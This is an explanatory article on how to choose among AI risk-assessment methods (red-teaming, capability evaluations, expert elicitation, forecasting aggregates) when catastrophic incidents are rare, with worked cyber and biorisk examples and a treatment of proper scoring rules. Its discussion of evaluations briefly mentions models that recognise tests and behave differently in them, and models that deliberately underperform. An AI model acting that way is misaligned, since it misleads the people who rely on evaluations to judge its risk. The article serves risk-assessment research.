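# Choosing between AI risk assessment methods when serious incidents are very rare

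## The methods and why it is hard to check them

AI risk assessment means judging how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. A risk assessment method is any procedure whose output people use to make that judgment. The four methods that matter most in decisions about the most capable models are red-teaming, capability evaluations, expert elicitation and forecasting aggregates. People began using all four for AI before there were many serious incidents to test them against.

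In a hypothetical but typical case, a developer is about to release a model and wants to know whether somebody will use it within a year in a cyberattack that does more than $100 million of damage. Its red team spent three weeks on the model and twice got it to write working attack code. The model scored 58% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, below the 70% threshold at which the company's policy calls for extra safeguards. A panel of security specialists put the probability of such an attack at 4%, while the median estimate from sixty forecasters was 0.3%. The attack code is a reason to delay the release, but the task score supports going ahead, and the specialists' estimate is about 13 times the forecasters' median.

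Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should test for each systemic risk with tools such as benchmarks and red-teaming, then estimate the risk's probability and severity, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They should use "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code does not define these methods and that the field has no consensus on what they are.

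### What each method does

Red-teaming came to AI from cybersecurity, which had taken it from war games. Testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, then list the failures they find and the inputs that led to them. The testers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, members of the public, or another AI model that generates attacks automatically. Red-teaming is designed to test whether anyone can make the system fail in these ways at all, and one reproducible success is enough to show that someone can. CSET (2025), drawing on a workshop with people from academia, government and industry, concluded that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and that it gives no quantified estimate of risk.

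The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, takes the same view of clean results. Red teams often miss bugs, especially when their access or resources are limited, so finding no risk does not mean that the risk is low. The report also notes that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming can give reliable and reproducible results. The make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can each change the outcome significantly, including which kinds of harm the team covers. Some guidelines now aim to address some of these problems. In the example, the developer has learned that the model can write working attack code. But the number of cases found, two, depends on this particular team and its three weeks of testing as well as on the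 model, and another team might have found none or twenty.

Many teams now also report an attack success rate, the fraction of attempted attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful. This rate does not measure the probability of harm, because it depends on which attacks the testers chose, and real users and criminals will choose others. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often cannot support even a comparison between two systems. Studies differ in what they count as success, which harmful requests they start from, and whether they score a single response to each request or the best of many.

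A capability evaluation measures what a model can do by scoring it on a fixed set of tasks. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run such evaluations before release. The score shows how well the model did on these tasks under these conditions, so it is only a lower bound on the model's abilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from that year. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of memory bug. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt. Bengio and colleagues report that models are also increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

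Even a perfect measurement of a model's capabilities would leave out who wants to attack, which targets they pick and what defences they meet. For this reason, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as an input to a risk estimate and objects to using them as the estimate itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes estimating harm from these scores as an open research problem, partly because real tasks have fuzzy goals and complicated surroundings that are hard to reproduce in tests.

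Expert elicitation tries to estimate the probability directly, through a structured procedure that asks specialists for probabilities or other quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the material alone and writes down an estimate with reasons. The organisers summarise these estimates by their median, which limits the effect of one extreme answer, and the group discusses its main disagreements. Everyone then estimates again, without having to agree or change their answer, and the organisers combine the results.

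An expert in such a study gives four numbers for each quantity: a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed 50 sets of these estimates from every expert for a single model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and puts the time required at weeks or months.

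A forecasting aggregate is a single probability combined from many people's forecasts, for instance by taking the median. The organisers put a question with a deadline to a crowd, which may include superforecasters, generalists selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. An elicitation panel relies on its specialists' knowledge of the subject, while a forecasting crowd relies on its size and, where there is one, its record of accuracy on other questions. Both methods measure how likely the participants think the event is, and the participants may be wrong. The result also depends on how their estimates are combined. Five forecasters who say 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 2% and 20% have a median of 0.3% and a mean of 4.5%, which is roughly the gap between the crowd and the panel in the example.

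### What it means to predict harm

A method predicts harm if its output matches what later happens. The output can match in two ways, calibration and discrimination, and a method can have one without the other. A method is calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the cases it rates at 10% should end in harm. A method discriminates if it gives higher probabilities to cases that end in harm than to cases that do not.

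Suppose ten of 100 model releases led to a serious incident. One method had given every release a 10% chance of an incident. It was perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't help decide which release to stop because it rated them all the same. Another method had given 80% to twenty releases and 40% to the other eighty, and all ten incidents came from the twenty. It separated the riskier releases from the safer ones well, but its probabilities were far too high, since the actual incident rates in the two groups were 50% and zero.

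Which failing matters more depends on the decision. Somebody who must hold back one of two models needs discrimination. Somebody with a fixed limit, say no release above a 1% chance of disaster, needs calibration as well. Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair: given enough outcomes, one can read "80%" as 50% and "40%" as close to zero, whereas no relabelling will get any information out of a method that says 10% every time. Evaluation scores and attack success rates can discriminate as they stand, if higher scores go with more harm, but the question of calibration does not arise until someone turns them into probabilities. (Proper scoring rules, the formulas for grading probabilities, reward both qualities and have a section of their own.)

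Any such check needs resolved outcomes, meaning cases in which people know whether the forecast event happened. It also needs an estimate of the base rate, which is how often the event happens per unit of exposure. Exposure is the number of opportunities for an incident, and it can be counted in conversations, model releases or system-years (one system in operation for one year). The base rate depends heavily on the unit. If each of the 100 releases above handled 100 million conversations, the ten incidents give a base rate of one in ten per release, or one in a billion per conversation.

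Incident counts are easy to misread without data on exposure, meaning how much AI systems are used. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes up how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely AI systems are used, and how often use leads to harm. The Stanford AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). If use had grown fivefold in that time, recorded incidents per use would have roughly halved. If journalists had also begun reporting a larger share of incidents, the true rate of harm would have fallen further.

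### Why there are so few outcomes

The harms that worry people most have seldom or never happened. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, set its threshold at death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or a billion dollars in damage (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). A year without such an event resolves a forecast but provides very little evidence about how accurate the forecaster is. If the developer goes the year without one, the forecasting crowd will have given that outcome a 99.7% probability and the specialists 96%, so both will be about as credible as before.

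Clean test results have the same weakness. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts with the hypothesis that it does so once in 2,000. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful output reduces the odds on the worse hypothesis by only a little, less than a quarter.

Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few serious accidents to learn from, so they broke a reactor disaster down into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined these to estimate the probability of the disaster. This approach depends on knowing in advance how the plant can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that frontier AI does not meet that condition, because the systems are general-purpose and operate in open-ended environments.

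Companies also withdraw models before a record can build up. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. Companies stopped serving a version after a median of sixteen months, and a frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. The market was growing fast, though, and the typical frontier version still on sale a year later earned about as much as before, so exposure does not end at once. But a forecast with a one-year horizon can resolve only once for a model that lasts sixteen months. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) records that Anthropic withdrew its entire Claude 3 series within about six months, ending in April 2026, and gave users between 60 and 114 days' warning.

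One option is to pool outcomes across models, since the aim is to test the method. This is reasonable up to a point, but it assumes that a method that worked on the last model will work on the next, and the methods keep changing. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them, so a track record built on that benchmark is little help with new models.

Some harms also occur without leaving a usable record. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection and one of the main public sources, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and that reports can trail events by months. Such databases depend on media coverage, so they miss harms that no journalist wrote about and, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), contain too much about large companies from the English-speaking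 world. A single entry can also represent many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found twelve matching entries for 2025 and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

The law fills little of the gap. California's SB 53 applies to a handful of frontier developers and to extreme events, and it does not require public disclosure. Legal definitions also differ. The EU's AI Act counts harm that has occurred, while SB 53 also counts some conduct that merely raises the risk of harm, which matters for the later section on near misses. Developers cannot rely on their own systems to show all the harm either. Sidhu and colleagues stress that no single organisation sees all the signs of harm, and they cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services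 in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Even a well-publicised incident may be impossible to attribute to a model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public databases lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that an investigator would need. Responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, or the user. If nobody reports an attack, or nobody traces it to the model, the comparison records a year without an incident, which counts against whichever method gave the higher probability. For example, if criminals used the developer's model for a $100 million attack and the victim never learned that the model had written the code, the forecasters' 0.3% would look like the better estimate.

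## Turning each method's output into a prediction that can be checked

The developer in the earlier example has four results: two pieces of working attack code, a task score of 58%, a probability of 4% from a panel of specialists and a probability of 0.3% from a crowd of forecasters. The attack code and the score are not predictions, so later events can't prove them right or wrong. The two probabilities are predictions, but they may be about different things. The specialists may have counted any large attack in which the model played a part, while the forecasters may have counted only attacks publicly traced to it. Before comparing the methods, the developer has to write down one question that all four can be used to answer.

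### Writing the question

A careless version would read:

> Will the model cause a major cyberattack in the next year?

Two people could agree on everything that happened that year and still give different answers. They might disagree about whether $40 million of damage is major, or whether a model causes an attack when it writes a tenth of the code. A version that a stranger could settle is much longer:

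> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will anyone use Model M to write or run code in a cyberattack that costs its victims more than $100 million in ransom, repairs and lost business? Model M means the version released on 1 January 2027 and any update sold under the same name. Forecasts should assume that it handles about 500 million conversations a month. Three investigators with no ties to the developer, appointed before the period starts, will decide the answer by 31 December 2028, using victims' accounts, police findings and the developer's logs. If they find a large enough attack but cannot tell whether the attacker used Model M, they will record the question as unresolved. If the developer withdraws Model M, the period ends that day.

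The threshold should depend on the decision. A developer more concerned with its legal duties might use the one in California's SB 53, which Jackson and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it would probably wait longer for an outcome. The usage figure is there because a model with ten times the users gives criminals more opportunities, and a forecaster who expected a small launch shouldn't be penalized for a large one. The rule on unresolved cases stops an attack that nobody could trace from counting as no attack, but it doesn't help with attacks that nobody discovers.

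The forecast needs a rule for what happens if the developer withdraws the model early. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, a 4% forecast for the year falls to about 1% when the model is withdrawn after three months (1 − 0.96^(1/4)). Adjusting the forecast this way is less simple than cancelling the question, but it keeps the most informative cases, which are any models that developers withdraw because they look dangerous.

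Published forecasts of biological disasters differ in the period they cover and the events they count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* has a deadline of 1 January 2030 and counts only widespread disease caused by something engineered. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, covers outbreaks in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and includes accidents as well as attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the yearly risk of an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. If an unmodified virus escaped from a laboratory in 2028 and killed 200,000 people, that would be evidence against a low forecast in Parry's survey but would not count in the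 other two.

### From a test result to a probability

Turning a score of 58% into a probability requires a model of how attacks happen. Touzet and colleagues argue that such a model needs a scenario, meaning the chain of events from the AI's abilities to the harm, and an estimate of how likely and how severe each part is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out six steps for doing this, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies them to cybercrime. The table shows the arithmetic for an invented scenario in which criminal gangs attack large companies.

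| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of getting in | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of then locking the victim's systems | 25% | 25% |
| Successful attacks per year | 5 | 12 |
| Share costing more than $100 million | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Expected attacks above $100 million per year | 0.010 | 0.024 |

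The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. For cybersecurity alone, there are 560 possible combinations according to the methodology paper. The team narrowed these to nine, using historical data, plausibility and the ways in which AI might help. The result omits harm by any other route, and participants in Jackson's workshop suspected that many current methods therefore give only a lower bound on risk. A crowd's forecast normally covers every route, so to compare the two, the developer must either add up enough scenarios or narrow the crowd's question to the scenarios modelled.

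Next, the modellers break each scenario into risk factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt does. They split the chance of success by stage of the attack. When every stage must succeed, they multiply the probabilities, as in the table. When an attacker has alternative routes, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all fail, so independent routes with chances of 10% and 20% give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

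The third step is to fill in the "without AI" column from incident records, case studies and expert review. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to one cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and noticing a planted error is easier than knowing the true value. Jackson and colleagues expect this column to become harder to fill in as fewer attacks are carried out without AI.

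The modellers then pick measurable indicators of what the AI can do. The methodology paper allows red-teaming results, incident reports and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. In practice it uses benchmarks, because they are inexpensive and can be run on any new model.

The fifth step, linking the indicator to the risk factors, depends most on judgment. The organisers show each specialist a benchmark task and ask them to suppose it is the hardest one that a model can solve more than nine times in ten. The specialist then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to the model is to succeed at this stage of the attack. The organisers repeat the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty and interpolate between the answers, which gives a rough curve from test performance to the value of the factor. The developer could use a red-team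 finding in the same way, by telling the specialists that a team twice got working attack code in three weeks, describing the team and its access, and asking how much this changes each row of the table.

Finally, a program combines the ranges that the specialists gave for each factor. It draws a value from each of one specialist's ranges, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times across all the specialists to produce a spread of possible risks. The table uses single values, which give an expected 0.024 large attacks a year. If attacks occur independently, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.024), or about 2.4%, which the developer can compare with the panel's 4% and the crowd's 0.3%.

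The figure for the same gangs without AI is 1.0%, so if every gang uses the model, it adds only 1.4 percentage points of risk, though the correct answer to the long question above is still 2.4%. Investigators can check the 2.4% against events because they can find out whether an attacker used the model, but they can't observe what the attacker would have done without it. The question therefore asks about use and avoids the word "cause".

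In seven of the nine cyber scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. Human specialists estimated the risk with AI present for only one scenario, and language models prompted to act as specialists supplied those estimates for the rest. The nine human specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. The cyber paper recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

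Small errors also compound. If each of six factors is twice its true value, the product is 64 times too high. The methodology paper acknowledges that a specialist asked one broad question may allow for routes that a detailed model leaves out, and that its models ignore some links between factors, for instance that a higher chance of success may attract more attackers. It is not known whether estimating the factors separately and multiplying them gives more accurate answers than asking for the final probability directly. But it does produce intermediate numbers, and some of these can be checked against evidence long before the final one can.

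### A worked case: the 2025 biorisk study

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked people directly how a test result would change the risk. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no conditions and then under 13 hypothetical results for AI models. In one of these, a model in early 2026 matches the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of laboratory experiments.

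The median expert put the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if a model reached that result. The generalists gave similar answers. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had reached the result by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most participants had not expected a model to do so until after 2030.

The study's participants were wrong by at least five years about when AI would pass the test. That is a serious miss, but it doesn't show whether 1.5% is the right risk once AI has passed, and that forecast has not resolved.

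The forecasters should have raised their overall estimate once they knew the test result. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% given that result can think the result at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Group medians need not follow this rule exactly. Once the result is certain, the same person should say 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts later in 2025, the median for 2028 was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after a laboratory trial found that AI helped less than most had expected. The survey's definition of the event was, if anything, broader, which should have raised the estimate.

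The respondents were different people, and they may have assumed stronger safeguards. The original question also asked people to imagine the result in early 2026. Anyone who had expected it after 2030 could infer that AI is advancing much faster than they thought, and that models in 2028 will be far more capable. Some of the rise to 1.5% may reflect that inference rather than the virology test. A question designed to isolate the test would also have to hold the general pace of progress fixed.

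The estimates for safeguards assume instead that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The median expert put the risk in that case at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Participants did not estimate the effect of safeguards on the virology-test scenario, so the fall to 0.4% is from 1.25%, not from that scenario's 1.5%.

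Righetti worked through the stages and got similar numbers. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to do the necessary laboratory work and gave useful help with planning, the yearly risk from lone attackers would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range for the higher figure was 0.15% to 13%. Eleven reviewers (six specialists and five superforecasters) gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the institute helped run Righetti's forecasting survey, the events differ, and people who read the same literature can make the same mistake.

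### Was it the test or the mapping?

A final probability can be wrong because the test mismeasured what the model can do or because the mapping from ability to harm was wrong. Someone who records only the final probability will not know which to fix.

Suppose that before release the developer records a test score of 58% and the specialists' curve, which gives a 2.4% chance of an attack at that score and 6% at a score of 80%. Some months later, outside researchers give the same model better tools and it scores 80%. The original test understated the model's ability, and the developer can now read the corrected forecast of 6% off the curve. If attacks across many such models turn out about as common as the corrected forecasts imply, the curve was sound. If the scores hold up on retesting and attacks are still several times more common than forecast, the curve was wrong. When a test understates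 ability and the curve overstates harm, the two errors can cancel out, and the forecast looks accurate until somebody improves the test.

Test errors deserve particular suspicion because they can affect many scenarios at once. If developers don't get a model's best performance in testing, or the model deliberately underperforms, the risk estimate is too low for every scenario that relies on the score. The methodology paper predicts that uncertainty about such underperformance would outweigh every other factor in a fuller risk model.

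In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes a way to check predictions about test results without any harm having to occur. A team sees a model's results on one set of tests and predicts its results on a second set, which the team may not run beforehand. A judge then grades the predictions. A team that does little better than chance on yes-or-no questions probably doesn't know how far the test results carry over to new situations. But the second set also consists of tests, so a good grade is little evidence about criminal use of the model. Developers can compare predictions about everyday misbehaviour with real conversations, but they can't do this for rare harms.

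People can separately record how they map test results to real-world risk by giving a risk for each possible result before anyone knows the real one. Parry and colleagues did this for future repeats of the laboratory trial. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded at the core tasks and 1.3% if half of them did. If a later trial finds 50%, the people who gave these estimates can't claim that they had always regarded such a result as harmless, or as proof of catastrophe. The trial wouldn't show whether 1.3% is correct, and Touzet and colleagues list validated mappings from laboratory tests to real-world risk among the things the field has yet to develop.

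### When acting on a warning removes the evidence

Suppose the developer fixes the weakness its red team found, releases the model and sees no large attack for a year. The fix may have prevented one, or none may have been coming, and the developer would see the same result in both cases. Jackson and colleagues describe this dilemma for risk models in general: nobody can show that a risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, but the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes.

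Prevention can even make a good method appear to rank risks in the wrong order. For example, a red team might report 100 weaknesses and rate 20 of them severe. If unfixed, each severe weakness would have a 30% chance of leading to an incident, and each of the others a 2% chance. The developer fixes only the severe ones. Over the next year, the severe weaknesses lead to no incidents and the others lead to one or two. Comparing the ratings with the incidents would then suggest that the weaknesses rated less severe were more dangerous.

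Forecasts have the same problem, but it is harder to see. A forecaster who expects the developer to fix whatever its testers find will give a lower probability than a specialist who pictures the model as it is today. Some of the gap between 0.3% and 4% in the example could come from this difference in assumptions rather than from disagreement about the danger.

The simplest remedy is to ask for two probabilities, one if the developer releases the model as it is and one if it makes a specified fix first. The biorisk study's 1.25% and 0.4% are a pair of this kind. The pair shows how much the participants think the fix would reduce the risk, and removes confusion about what each of them assumed. But only one of the two situations will happen. If the developer makes the fix, it should cancel the forecast for the unfixed model, because scoring a year without an incident as a "no" would penalize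 whoever gave the warning. The drawback of cancelling is that a red team that exaggerates every danger and always gets its fix never has its warnings tested.

Registering predictions before any mitigation deals with some of this. Before its engineers start work on the fix, the developer would give an outsider a dated copy of the question, the test result, the mapping and both probabilities, so that nobody can later adjust the warning to fit what happened. The developer can also keep a copy of the unfixed model in a secure setting and have new testers attack both versions, to check whether the weakness was real and whether the fix works. These tests would not show whether criminals would have found the weakness.

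Predictions about trends can still hold after any single model is fixed. The methodology paper proposes registering the expected results of uplift studies. It also uses one of its models to predict that once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, each attacker in one class will carry out substantially more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and threaten to publish it. Security companies should be able to see a rise of that size. Attributing the rise to AI would be harder, because the models and the attackers' methods change from month to month, and defences can improve in the meantime.

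Good records do not remove the incentive to overestimate a model's abilities. Chan points out that a regulator might reasonably penalise underestimates more than overestimates, but that developers would then learn to overestimate. Chan suggests grading the reasoning along with the predicted number, or looking for people who consistently overestimate across many predictions.

A third remedy is to compare fixed failures with similar unfixed ones. Unfixed cases arise without any planning, because a competitor may ignore a weakness that the developer repaired, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the old version even after its developer fixes it. If 30 weaknesses are fixed immediately and lead to one incident, while 30 similar ones go unfixed for six months and lead to nine, the warnings probably identified real risks. The two groups may not be similar, though, since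 developers usually fix the worst failures first. Attackers blocked by a fix may also switch to an unfixed weakness, which adds incidents to the unfixed group and makes the fixes look more effective than they were.

Repairing weaknesses in random order would solve the problem of which failures come first. This is acceptable for minor weaknesses when the engineers cannot repair them all at once, but not for a weakness that might lead to a $100 million attack. These comparisons will therefore mostly test a method on its less serious findings.

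## Scoring forecasts when the event almost never happens

If two methods have given probabilities for the same questions, grading them by the gap between the probability and the outcome rewards forecasters for saying that an unlikely disaster can't happen. Under this formula, a forecast of 1% gets a penalty of 0.01 if nothing happens and 0.99 if the event happens. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% would therefore expect a penalty of about 0.02 for saying so and only 0.01 for saying zero.

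A proper scoring rule removes this incentive, because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. The two in widest use are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. For a forecast probability p, they are:

| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − p)² | p² |
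| Logarithmic score | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) |

Lower is better for both. Some papers, including *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), reverse the signs so that higher is better, which does not change any rankings.

Let p be the forecast probability and q the true probability. The expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the expected score is lowest there and the Brier score is proper. The expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is also at p = q.

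Scoring encourages honest forecasts only if the reward is proportional to the score. MacKay points out that when only the top scorer wins a prize, forecasters who are behind near the end do better by exaggerating and hoping to get lucky. A developer that plans to keep only the top-scoring method gives forecasters the same reason to exaggerate.

Proper scores depend on both calibration and discrimination, which can be separated. In the earlier example of 100 releases, the method that gave every release 10% has an average Brier score of 0.09, while the one that gave 80% to twenty releases and 40% to the rest has a much worse score of 0.196. A standard decomposition, which MacKay sets out, attributes 0.146 of the 0.196 to miscalibration, so recalibrating the second method would lower its score to 0.05. Choosing between the methods by their total scores alone would therefore mean rejecting the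 more useful one.

### One event against hundreds of non-events

Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% on every question and another says 1%.

| | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, no event | 0.000001 | 0.000100 | 0.000099 |
| Brier, event | 0.998001 | 0.980100 | 0.017901 |
| Logarithmic, no event | 0.00100 | 0.01005 | 0.00905 |
| Logarithmic, event | 6.908 | 4.605 | 2.303 |

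The forecaster who said 0.1% gains a tiny lead each time nothing happens, but loses far more ground to the one who said 1% when the event occurs. One event outweighs about 180 non-events under the Brier score (0.017901/0.000099) and about 250 under the logarithmic score (2.303/0.00905). For the developer's panel at 4% and the crowd at 0.3%, one event outweighs about 46 and 68 non-events respectively, so the crowd could be ahead for dozens of model-years and fall behind after one attack.

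The forecasters also tie at different event rates, 0.55% under the Brier score and 0.39% under the logarithmic score. If the true rate is 0.5%, the Brier score ranks the 0.1% forecast first, because it is off by 0.4 percentage points and the 1% forecast is off by 0.5. The logarithmic score ranks the 1% forecast first, because it is off by a factor of two and the 0.1% forecast is off by a factor of five. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited outcomes, so the choice of score should depend on what the forecasts are for. Evaluators should also choose the score before they see the outcomes, or they may be tempted to pick the one that favours their preferred forecaster.

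### Small probabilities and forecasts of zero

The Brier score barely separates small probabilities because the expected penalty for an error is (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the true probability, and this depends only on the absolute size of the error. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the truth is 1% loses an average of 0.000081 per question, the same as one who says 50.9% when the truth is 50%. Hardly any decision would depend on the second error, but understating the risk of a disaster tenfold could easily change whether a developer releases a model. The logarithmic score is about 25 times as sensitive to a small error near 1% as to one near 50%.

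*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of one in 1,000, and a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of one in 400. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score altogether. That seems too strong, because the true probability still gets the best expected score, and someone who would act the same way on a forecast of zero or one in 400 loses little by treating them as close. For catastrophic AI risks, though, one in 400 may be far above the acceptable limit, so the logarithmic score is the better main measure.

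The drawback of the logarithmic score is that a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. The penalty is 6.9 for a forecast of one in 1,000 and 13.8 for one in a million. Later success can't make up for an infinite penalty, and MacKay compares this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. The penalty is fair for somebody who really was certain, but a survey participant may type 0% for a small risk because the form only accepts whole numbers.

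*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, shows that capping the penalty makes the score improper. Suppose the cap is the penalty for a forecast of 0.1%. A forecaster who believes the risk is 0.05% gets the same penalty if the event happens whether they say 0.05% or zero, and saying zero scores slightly better if it doesn't, so their best choice is to say zero. It is better to let people enter very small numbers and refuse zeros. If some zeros have already come in, the organisers can raise every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% and score it as 0.1% whether or not the event happens. Nobody then gains by understating a risk, although forecasts of 0.01% and 0.1% will get the same score.

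Wrongly recorded outcomes are a second problem for the logarithmic score. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, with a fixed share of outcomes recorded the wrong way round. Even a forecaster who knows every true probability can then score better by avoiding extreme answers. By their formula, if 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, the forecaster should never give a probability below about 4% or above about 96%. Such error rates are realistic, since they cite a study in which an automated system for settling questions was wrong 1–5% of the time.

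Wrongly recorded outcomes can distort scores much more when every question is about a rare event. If the true rate is 0.1%, 10,000 questions will contain about ten events. Recording 1% of outcomes wrongly adds about 100 events that never happened, which raises the recorded rate to 1.1%. A forecaster who said 1% then beats one who said 0.1% under either score, even though 0.1% was correct. Overlooked incidents lower the recorded rate, which favors forecasts that are too low. Since a single event can affect the score more than hundreds of non-events, investigators should check every recorded event and a sample of the non-events.

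### Keeping rare and common questions apart

A forecaster's average score usually covers very different kinds of questions. Paleka and colleagues describe a set of 100 questions, 50 about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on all the other questions, and gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events, but has modest skill on the 50% questions and lowers the score on those from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster gets a better average score of about 0.1.

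Anyone who used these averages to choose a forecaster for catastrophic risks would pick the one with no insight into rare events. A forecaster who always gives the base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 at a base rate of 50% but only 0.0475 at 5%, so insight can improve the score much less on the rare questions. The logarithmic score would narrow the gap between the two forecasters but not close it. If the second forecaster reached 0.15 by saying 82% or 18% on each even question, and was well calibrated, the average logarithmic scores would be about 0.35 for the first forecaster and 0.34 for the second.

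The remedy is to score questions about rare and common events separately and report both results. The organisers need to sort the questions by how likely the events seemed beforehand, for instance by their historical rates, and not by what happened.

### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people judge forecasters by whether they predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though they were later acquitted on appeal. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if forecasts are judged only on the disasters that happened, false alarms carry no penalty, so the best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

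Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse forecaster. "Forecaster's Dilemma" demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated observations of a partly predictable quantity. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each observation. An "extremist" had the same information but always added a large constant to the forecast. Over all the observations, the first forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. On the largest 5% of observations alone, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

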